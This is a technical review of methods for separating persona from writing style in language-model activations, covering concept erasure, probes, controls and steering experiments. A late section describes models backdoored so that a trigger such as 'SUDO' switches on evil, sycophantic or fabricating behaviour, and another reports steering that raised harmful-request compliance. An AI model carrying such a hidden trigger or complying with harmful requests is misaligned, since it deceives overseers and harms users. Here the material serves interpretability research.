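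They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 350 maths problems, once after "You are an assistant" and once after an instruction such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji". They averaged the activations over the whole prompt and ran INLP until its classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. At layer 20, this meant removing 18 to 23 directions in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

They then tested how well new classifiers could recover the persona label from what was left of Llama's activations. As well as a linear classifier, they used two that can draw curved boundaries, one based on a radial basis function (RBF) kernel and the other a small neural network. Chance is 50%:

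| Persona | Directions removed | Linear | RBF kernel | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji | 22 | 55.3% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Capitals | 22 | 48.9% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Indian culture | 20 | 51.6% | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Chinese | 23 | 49.0% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| Refusal | 22 | 49.9% | 72.6% | 64.4% |
| Frustrated | 18 | 50.7% | 76.3% | 63.0% |

INLP therefore worked roughly as designed, removing linearly decodable information, but much information survived in nonlinear form. It is less clear what that information was about, because the averages cover the instruction as well as the maths problem. The classifiers may have recovered traces of the words "uses emoji", or of the longer prompt, rather than a state that would carry over into the reply.

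For example, suppose formal replies all sit at 0 on some coordinate, while half the casual replies sit at −1 and half at +1. Both averages are 0 and no single cut-off separates the groups well, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. This matters less for a persona score than it might appear from the table, because a linear score along that coordinate would have the same average for both styles, so comparing averages would be sound. However, a monitor that flags every reply scoring below −0.5 would still flag half the casual replies and none of the formal ones.

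The number of directions removed is a bigger practical worry. For emoji, the first direction had a cosine of 0.763 with the plain difference between the two averages, the second 0.202, and the twenty-second 0.078. When Malik and ElSherief amplified the emoji persona in other tasks, the first direction alone gave about 9.5 emoji per response, and all 22 together gave 13.5. The early directions produce most of the effect. Projecting the later ones out of a persona vector still removes part of it, and that part may have little to do with style.

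In their closest test to removing a single style, they built a subspace from an instruction not to use commas and weakened it in prompts that also contained other instructions. Compliance with the comma rule fell by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions stayed within 8%. However, answer quality varied by up to 20% and the other instructions were mostly about format, so the test doesn't show that the method would preserve a character.

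### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, in 2023. It needs no repeated training of classifiers. For labelled activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the steps are:

1. Subtract $\mu$ and whiten the activations, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has a variance of one and no two directions are correlated.
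2. In the whitened space, find the directions that covary with the style labels, and project them out.
3. Undo the whitening and add $\mu$ back.

For one contrast, such as formal and casual, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two average activations. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the three steps reduce to a formula:

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

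The fraction estimates the text's style from its activation. It rises by 1 when the activation moves by $\delta$, and LEACE subtracts the fraction times $\delta$ from the activation. This resembles the regression adjustment, except that it estimates style from the activation instead of counting contractions.

LEACE makes the average activation the same for both styles on the data used to compute it. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss on that data than a constant guess, for any of the usual convex training losses. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It removes one direction for a two-way contrast, whereas INLP needed to remove about 20 or 30 in the persona study. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect the style, for the same reason as with INLP.

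LEACE's projection isn't symmetric, so someone who wants to correct the persona vector instead of the activations has to use the transposed version:

$$v' = v - \Sigma^{-1}\delta\,\frac{\langle \delta, v\rangle}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

This vector is at right angles to $\delta$, as it would be after orthogonal projection, but LEACE minimizes the change to the scores rather than to the vector. In the example with $v = (3,4)$, suppose both coordinates have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5. Orthogonal projection gives $(0,4)$ and LEACE gives $(0,5.5)$, because 5.5 times the second coordinate is the best prediction of the raw score from that coordinate alone.

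LEACE requires an estimate of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has over eight million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions. A few hundred rewrites can't estimate these well, so LEACE's guarantee would hold for those rewrites but could fail on new ones. For a small set of rewrites, projecting out the average differences is probably safer, and it also makes the averages equal.

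### Removing related vectors from one another

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, removed the overlap between related vectors and measured what effects each vector still had. The vectors represented three parts of empathy in supportive replies: expressing warmth or concern (emotional reactions), showing an understanding of the person's situation (interpretations), and asking about it (explorations). In each of three models, they computed the vector for each part by subtracting the average activation of 100 replies that lacked it from the average activation of 100 replies that had it. They then projected each vector away from the other two and rescaled it to its original length.

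With Llama, they steered with each vector before and after the projection and had a classifier rate the replies from 0 to 2:

| Vector | Squared length removed | Effect before | Effect after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reactions | 9% | +0.080 | +0.105 |
| Explorations | 20% | +0.570 | +0.480 |
| Interpretations | 27% | +0.320 | +0.160 |

Removing the style directions took away about a quarter of the interpretations vector's squared length but half its effect, so the share of squared length removed is a poor guide to how much behaviour depends on the removed part. These results come from single runs, though. When only the random seed for generating text changed, the interpretations effect varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the rise for emotional reactions is within the noise.

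The cosines between the vectors produced an odd result. Before the projection, interpretations and explorations had a cosine of −0.45 in Llama, and afterwards +0.45. Ha and colleagues attribute the flip to the projection removing different shared components from each vector. It follows from the algebra and would happen with any vectors. Take two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one with cosine $c$. Removing each from the other leaves $a - cb$ and $b - ca$, and

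$$\langle a - cb,\; b - ca\rangle = -c(1-c^2)$$

If two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are each projected away from the other, both residuals have a squared length of $1-c^2$ and their cosine is exactly $-c$, so they overlap as much as before, with the opposite sign. With three vectors, each projected away from the other two, the new cosine between any pair is minus their partial correlation, which matches all three figures reported for Llama. A researcher should therefore project the persona vector away from the original style directions and leave the style directions unchanged.

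The most useful result for persona work is that choosing better-matched examples reduced the overlap between Llama's empathy vectors. In the original sets, replies that scored high on one part of empathy tended to differ from low-scoring replies on the other two parts as well. Ha and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from sets in which the high and low replies had identical scores on those other parts. The cosine between interpretations and explorations moved closer to zero, from −0.406 to −0.137, as did the one between interpretations and emotional reactions, from −0.395 to −0.124. Steering still worked about as well. This was one run on one model, without confidence intervals for the cosines, but it suggests that much of the original overlap came from the choice of examples.

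A persona vector could easily overlap with a style direction because the examples used to compute it differ in style as well as persona. It therefore makes sense to balance style across the examples first, then project out only any overlap that remains.

### Heads that carry both persona and style

*Steering at the Source*, by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to doubt that persona and style can be cleanly separated inside a model. They looked for the attention heads that contribute most to persona vectors for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and being a "loser". In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in layer 14 stood out for all six. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 did, although they used three heads in layer 19 to steer hallucination. They named these "style modulation heads" and concluded that they govern both persona and style.

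To test this, they told Qwen to adopt each trait and set the output of the high-contribution heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two more layers as well. The trait ratings fell sharply, while removing random heads had little effect. Scores for coherence and general knowledge barely changed. The pattern was less clear in two larger models, where the effective heads were spread over several layers.

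The experiments show that these heads matter for traits, but not how much they affect persona and how much they affect style, because Izawa and colleagues never varied one without the other. Some of their prompts also prescribed a style. One prompt for "passionate" allowed exclamation points, and its neutral counterpart banned them. The prompts for "evil" were about intentions such as causing suffering, and the best evidence that the heads affect more than diction is that the same heads mattered for both traits. This evidence is inconclusive, because an evil character also writes differently from a helpful one.

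Even if the three heads carry both persona and style, the two could still have separate directions. Each head in these models writes to the residual stream through 128 numbers, so three heads can write in up to 384 independent directions. Switching off a head would remove both persona and style, but projection could in principle remove one and keep the other. A researcher could check this by recording the three heads' outputs for every combination of persona and style, then comparing the directions of the persona and style effects.

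Complete separation still seems unlikely, because of the overlap Nadaf measured and because some traits, such as politeness, are partly ways of writing. Malik and ElSherief saw a small example of this when they replaced "uses emoji", a style, with "likes emojis", a preference. The subspace built from the preference also controlled how many emoji the model used, but less strongly, with an emoji score of 0.443 at the amplified setting, compared with 0.539 for the style subspace. The list of styles is also open-ended, so a vector corrected for formality and bullet points may still respond to sarcasm. Projection can produce a score that is unaffected by a stated list of style changes, but it also removes a measurable amount of persona signal.

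### Controls for a corrected vector

Removing even a random subspace shortens the persona vector a little, so the researcher needs to know how much shortening to expect by chance. By the $k/d$ rule, removing 22 random directions out of 4,096 reduces the squared length by about 0.5% on average. If removing the style subspace reduces it by 36%, the number of directions alone can't explain the reduction.

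Random directions are a weak control, as they were in Nadaf's interventions. A stronger control reuses the rewrites. For each pair, the researcher randomly chooses which version counts as formal, then builds the style directions as before. This largely cancels the true style effect and leaves a subspace of the same rank in the part of the space where real text varies. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range for how much of the persona vector, and of the score shift under study, such a subspace removes by chance. The real style subspace should remove clearly more of the shift than these random relabelings do.

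Correction can also change a vector's length. In the example, it shortens the vector from 5 to 4, so a score shift could shrink only because the scale has changed. For steering, a shorter vector has a weaker effect, so the corrected vector should be rescaled to its original length, as Ha and colleagues did. For scoring, dividing each vector's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of neutral replies is better. Rescaling by length can mislead when little of the vector is left. The badly corrected vector $(-0.84, 1.12)$ has a length of 1.4, and stretching it back to 5 would multiply its scores by about 3.6, including the noise, without restoring any of the persona signal. A corrected vector has to be tested on new replies to see whether it still detects persona.

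## Checking a corrected persona score

A persona score that is properly corrected for style stays the same when only the style of a reply changes (specificity) and changes when only the persona changes (sensitivity). It needs both properties, because a score that never changed would be perfectly specific but would not detect persona.

### One change at a time

The simplest test uses new replies in the four combinations of the earlier invented example, a default or cold persona in plain prose or pirate speech. None of these replies should have helped to build the persona vector or the style directions. Suppose the average effects, in standard deviations of each vector's scores on neutral replies, are:

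| Change | Raw score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default to cold, same style | −0.80 | −0.65 |
| Plain prose to pirate speech, same persona | −1.20 | −0.04 |

The correction removed almost all of the response to pirate speech and about a fifth of the response to coldness.

Whether −0.04 is close enough to zero depends on how noisy the estimate is. Finding "no significant effect" of style is weak evidence that the effect is small, because small samples often produce that result even when the effect is large. The researcher should decide in advance how large a style effect would be harmless, say 0.15, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies between −0.15 and 0.15. With 100 independent replies in each combination, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.16, which fails. With 400, it runs from −0.14 to 0.06, which passes.

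The test should measure each style's effect on the score separately. If pirate speech raises the score and bullet points lower it by the same amount, the average style effect is zero, but the score is still unreliable. The test should also use a persona change about as large as the one under investigation, because a score that drops when the model plays a murderer may not change when a customer-service bot becomes slightly curt.

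### New personas, styles and topics

A corrected score can work for coldness and pirate speech but fail on other personas and styles, so the researcher should test it on whole personas, styles and topics that were held out, not just on a random sample of replies.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested a probe on topics left out of its training. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to calculate how much each model preferred each task, called the task's utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left out each of 14 topics in turn and tested the probe on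 the missing topic, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872.

The probe's direction was less stable than its predictions. Gilg and colleagues rebuilt Gemma's probe five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. The rebuilt probes' cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A researcher who rebuilds a persona vector from different questions should therefore measure its overlap with style again.

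Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested whether persona vectors could make probes transfer better. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles (such as "spin doctor"), seven honest roles (such as "ombudsman") and its default assistant. Each role answered ten questions about whether to leave out awkward facts. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer-14 activations for each role and ran principal component analysis on the averages. A reply's persona coordinates are its projections onto the leading components. They built a second set of coordinates for sycophancy from five sycophantic roles, five blunt ones and the default.

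They then trained logistic regressions on the first three coordinates, using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, and tested each probe on its own dataset and on the others. Their baselines were probes trained on the full activations, on a random subspace, and on the leading components of the dataset's own activations.

Probes using persona coordinates transferred better than probes using full activations between most pairs of different datasets, especially where the full-activation probes transferred worst. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the coordinates sometimes did worse. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. The coordinates helped most between clusters. Coordinates built from both kinds of role also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy. Results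 for Llama 3-8B were broadly similar.

This is the pattern to expect if persona coordinates discard cues peculiar to one dataset, but having fewer inputs could also produce it. The full activations have about 3,000 numbers and the training sets have between 84 and 599 examples, so an ordinary probe can easily overfit. Reducing its inputs to any three coordinates might help. Mahadik and Skapars address this with random and dataset-specific baselines, but mostly plot the results without discussing them. For the separate deception and sycophancy tests, the random subspace also had only one dimension, which makes it a weak control for three coordinates.

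The sycophancy test sets are small, with 22 to 40 examples. An AUROC of 0.75 on 40 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.08, so a gain of 0.1 on one pair of datasets could be noise. The datasets also differ in subject, format and writing style, so the results don't show which of these differences don't affect the coordinates. Flatterers and blunt advisers write differently, and the sycophancy coordinates probably include some of that difference. Scoring pirate, poetic and sarcastic replies, as Kumar did for deception probes, would show how much writing style affects the scores.

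### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A good result also needs to be compared with what the same procedure produces by chance, using a shuffled-label test. The researcher randomly swaps the "cold" and "default" labels, rebuilds and corrects the vector, and measures how well it separates the held-out replies. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance results, and the real vector should separate the replies better than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

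The researcher should swap the labels of whole system prompts rather than of individual replies, because replies to the same prompt resemble one another. Five pairs of prompts allow only $2^5 = 32$ assignments of the labels, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03.

A control task uses labels that are arbitrary but consistent. For example, with 20 roles in the training data, a researcher could randomly label ten "red" and ten "blue", train a probe to tell red from blue, and test it on new replies from the same roles. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising individual roles. If another probe identifies cold characters 95% of the time and the colour probe identifies red ones 90% of the time, recognising roles could account for most of the first probe's success. It is important to test on new personas because recognising training roles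 doesn't help there, and no probe can predict the colour of an unseen role better than chance.

Control tasks matter most when there are few examples. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of $d+1$ points unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. So when each reply has thousands of activation values, a perfect fit to a few hundred replies is no evidence of a persona direction.

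Researchers can shuffle the persona's content as well as its label. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether a model playing a historical figure represents that figure's beliefs as true. They used a truth probe, which scores statements as true or false, to compare falsehoods the figure would have believed with falsehoods the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether exists.

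One method put 32 questions and answers about a figure's life into the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the scores of believed falsehoods relative to rejected ones by 0.88. Facts taken at random from other figures' lives raised them by 0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts by 0.33 to 0.36. About three quarters of the effect therefore didn't depend on having the right person. In Qwen 3 8B, the matching facts raised the relative scores by 1.18, while facts from other figures' lives lowered them by 0.27. Comparing only persona with no persona would not have shown this difference between the models.

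### Random directions with matched geometry

Because random directions are such a weak control, Danilov and colleagues used a stricter one in their study of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B. They wanted to know whether certain features push the model along an axis from its default assistant to role-played characters. A feature that already points partly along the axis will do so trivially, so they allowed for its cosine with the axis:

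1. They added a feature's direction to the activations while the model played a character, subtracted it in another run, and measured how far apart the two runs were along the axis at each later layer.
2. They did the same with 40 random features from the same autoencoder, at the same strength.
3. At each layer, they fitted a line that predicted the random features' separation from their cosine with the axis.
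4. They subtracted the line's prediction from the separation that the original feature produced.

With $\Delta_f$ for the feature's separation, $\cos_f$ for its cosine with the axis and $\sigma$ for the spread of the random features around the line, the result is

$$z_f = \frac{\Delta_f - (\beta_0 + \beta_1\cos_f)}{\sigma}$$

Strengthening the features of interest made text more vivid, and suppressing them brought back assistant-like speech. At the layer where each feature had its largest effect, $z$, which compares that effect with those of random features, ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. If random features vary roughly normally, about 16% of them would reach 1.0 and about 0.01% would reach 3.7. Picking each feature's best layer inflates $z$. The p-values were below one in a million at most layers, but they test only whether a feature's excess effect is consistent across 40 prompts.

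The control's fitted line may be unreliable for a feature with a large cosine, because most random features have cosines near zero.

Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer that didn't come from the autoencoder. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of them changed the output consistently enough to pass the study's filter. A few changed the tone, for example to "melancholic" or "soft", but none made characters behave like the assistant. A change of tone after steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents persona, or even style.

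A corrected persona vector can have a matched control too. If $c$ is its cosine with the raw vector, the researcher can build comparison vectors that have the same cosine:

$$r = c\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w$$

Here $\hat v$ is the raw vector scaled to unit length, and $w$ is a random unit vector orthogonal to it, preferably drawn from differences between neutral replies. On average, these vectors keep equal shares of the raw vector's persona and style responses. For the same loss of style response, the corrected vector should keep clearly more of the persona response than they do. Comparing it only with random subspaces of equal rank wouldn't test this.

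### Separating a changed model from a changed probe

Fine-tuning can change how a model's activations encode a property, so a probe trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned model badly. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model may have a different scale or zero point, so its scores may not be directly comparable with the original probe's. A two-by-two design scores the same texts with both models and both probes.

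Sturgeon and colleagues used this design on 30 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned on 300 answers in the voice of a person or fictional character, from Marie Curie to Gandalf. For each version, they retrained the truth probe on the same datasets as the original and scored 14,400 statements. The average scores were:

| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
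| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

When each model is scored with its own probe, the score falls by 0.715, from −0.891 to −1.606. Changing only the model lowers the score by 0.351 or 0.289, depending on which probe is used, for an average of 0.320. Changing only the probe lowers it by 0.426 or 0.364, depending on which model is scored, for an average of 0.395. More than half of the apparent change therefore comes from the probe. The interaction is small (+0.062) but clearly above zero.

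The retrained probes point in nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine of about 0.97. For the Darwin model, the two probes' scores had a rank correlation of 0.99. Changing the probe mostly shifts all scores by a similar amount, so comparisons between statements remain usable even when the averages are misleading.

Some kinds of training changed the probe much more. At a later layer, the average cosine between the retrained and original probes was 0.82 after fine-tuning on in-character answers and 0.40 after Open Character Training, which also trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and on its own self-descriptions. After Open Character Training, falsehoods the character believed moved towards "true" on both probes. Only on the retrained probe did true statements that people in the character's era would have rejected, such as germ theory for a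 figure before the 1850s, move towards "false". In a separate behavioural test, these models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which gives some support to the retrained probe's result.

The design carries over to persona vectors if both models read the same fixed texts. If the second vector were built from the fine-tuned model's own replies, it would also reflect any change in that model's writing style. The researcher can then rescale each model's scores so that reference default replies average 0 and reference cold replies average 1, much as Sturgeon and colleagues did with false and true statements. This removes differences in scale and zero point between the models. It would also remove a real persona change that moved every score equally, so the researcher should also report the uncalibrated scores.

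### Finding cases where the explanations disagree

The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues might track either how much the model likes a task or a property of the task, such as whether it is harmful. These are hard to tell apart in the default assistant, which tends to dislike harmful tasks. An evil character should like harmful tasks, so the two explanations predict opposite results under an evil persona.

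Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless version on the same topic, and gave Gemma a prewritten response that carried out the task. Under the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. They also trained a probe on a separate model's text embeddings of the same conversations. That probe scored the harmful versions 3.23 lower under the default assistant and still 1.01 lower under the evil persona.

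The change of sign is evidence that Gemma's probe tracks the current persona's evaluation. But the text-embedding probe lost about two thirds of its gap, so the words of the conversation can explain much of the shift. The sign also changed only in Gemma at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap shrank but kept its sign.

In a finer-grained test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". For each edit, they ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score changed. The task matching the edited sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that recorded only the task's topic couldn't produce this result, but the edited sentence does mention both the topic and an attitude to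 it.

They also considered whether the probe only tracks obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, steering along its direction should push an evil character towards harmful tasks. But the evil character tended to choose a harmless task when they added the direction to that task's tokens. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on drawing attention to a task.

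The blunt but helpful replies and gracious but unhelpful ones suggested earlier as training examples can serve as this kind of test for a persona score. If the gracious replies score higher on kindness, the score probably reflects manner.

### Agreement with behaviour

Behaviour can help check what a persona score means, provided that the behaviour isn't just more style. A model can sound like a character without defending that character's beliefs. The fine-tuned characters in Sturgeon and colleagues took on the right identity in 98.4% of their answers. But when the researchers presented one of a character's false beliefs as the model's own earlier statement and replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended the belief only 14.2% of the time. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking in character.

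The truth probe's scores partly predicted which claims the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation within each character averaged only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. Plausible statements might score high and be defended strongly for unrelated reasons, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each statement's score, and the relationship remained.

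A persona score should predict behaviour among replies with the same persona prompt and style, because a correlation across all replies could arise from the prompt changing both the score and the behaviour. Tool calls, sums of money and choices between two options are better measures of behaviour than a judge's rating of warmth, since style has little room to affect them.

### What steering adds

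To test whether the preference vector affects behaviour, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of another. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of a typical activation's length, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. The probe predicted preferences even better in Qwen, but steering had no comparable effect there, so an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

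Steering alone can't show that a direction represents persona and not style. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation moves it along a style direction $b$ by

$$\alpha\langle v,b\rangle$$

If the steering vector isn't at right angles to the style direction $b$, steering changes both persona and style. Even a vector at right angles to $b$ can change the style of the output, because the later layers are nonlinear and because a different character may write differently. A judge who calls the steered text colder could be reacting to the persona or the style.

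One way to check the correction is to steer separately with the corrected vector, $v'$, and the removed part, $v-v'$, at the same strength, and measure both the model's choices and its style. If $v'$ changes what the model chooses and $v-v'$ changes only how it writes, the separation has worked. If $v-v'$ changes choices as much as $v'$ does, the correction probably removed some of the persona.

The effect of steering can also depend on which persona the model is playing. In open-ended conversations, the same preference vector made Gemma's evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. It did raise the rate at which the default assistant complied with harmful requests, from 0% to 65% at one setting. Steering tests therefore need to cover more than one persona and measure more than one outcome.

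### A persona that switches on a trigger

Fine-tuned models whose character changes when a trigger appears seem ideal for testing a persona score. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, made such models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each trait (evil, sycophancy or making things up), they used 500 training examples with a trigger such as "SUDO" before the question and a reply showing the trait. Another 500 examples paired the same kind of question, without the trigger, with an ordinary, harmless reply. After training, a judge model's trait ratings rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near the original level without it.

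The comparison uses the same question and model in both conditions, so a poorly fitting probe would affect both. But the trigger changes style as well as persona. Su and colleagues generated the replies by giving a model a character description, and they describe the variation as "behavioral style rather than topical content". The judge's rating is also based on the finished text, so it can't separate a malicious disposition from a menacing writing style.

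A second trigger would make this a proper test. The researcher could train the model to give harmful advice in plain prose when a prompt contains one rare word, and good advice in a villain's voice when it contains another. A corrected evil score should change with the first word but not the second. A third rare word with no trained response would show how much an unusual token alone changes the score.

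Contrastive teacher forcing would also work here, with the model reading the same neutral reply with and without each trigger. If the score rises with the harmful-advice trigger but not with the other two, that would be good evidence that it measures the character the model is about to play.

### What to report

A report of a persona shift should let readers see how much depends on the correction. For the chatbot that became both cold and piratical, it might look like this:

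| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Raw change | −2.00, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.86 |
| Corrected change | −0.69, 95% interval −0.95 to −0.43 |
| Tokens and layer | Final-answer tokens only, averaged within each reply, at layer 20 |
| Style measures | Pirate speech, formality and bullet points, with 200 rewrites for each |
| Checks passed | Pirate speech changes the corrected score by −0.04; coldness changes it by −0.65; results hold for four new personas |
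| Checks failed | Sarcasm changes the corrected score by −0.30; steering has no effect on refund decisions |

The interval for the corrected change is wider because the correction is itself an estimate. To compute the interval, the researcher resamples the questions, persona prompts and style rewrites, and rebuilds the vector and the correction each time. Resampling only the scored replies would treat the vector as exact.

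The report should also say which choices the researchers made after seeing the results, such as the layer, the number of style directions or the steering strength. Gilg and colleagues disclose this for the range of steering strengths they display. They also report that their probe barely transferred between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, so their conclusion about shared preferences applies mainly to personas set by a prompt.

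Failed checks should be reported with the corrected change because they affect its size. If the chatbot's new replies are about as sarcastic as those in the test, sarcasm could account for 0.30 of the remaining 0.69.
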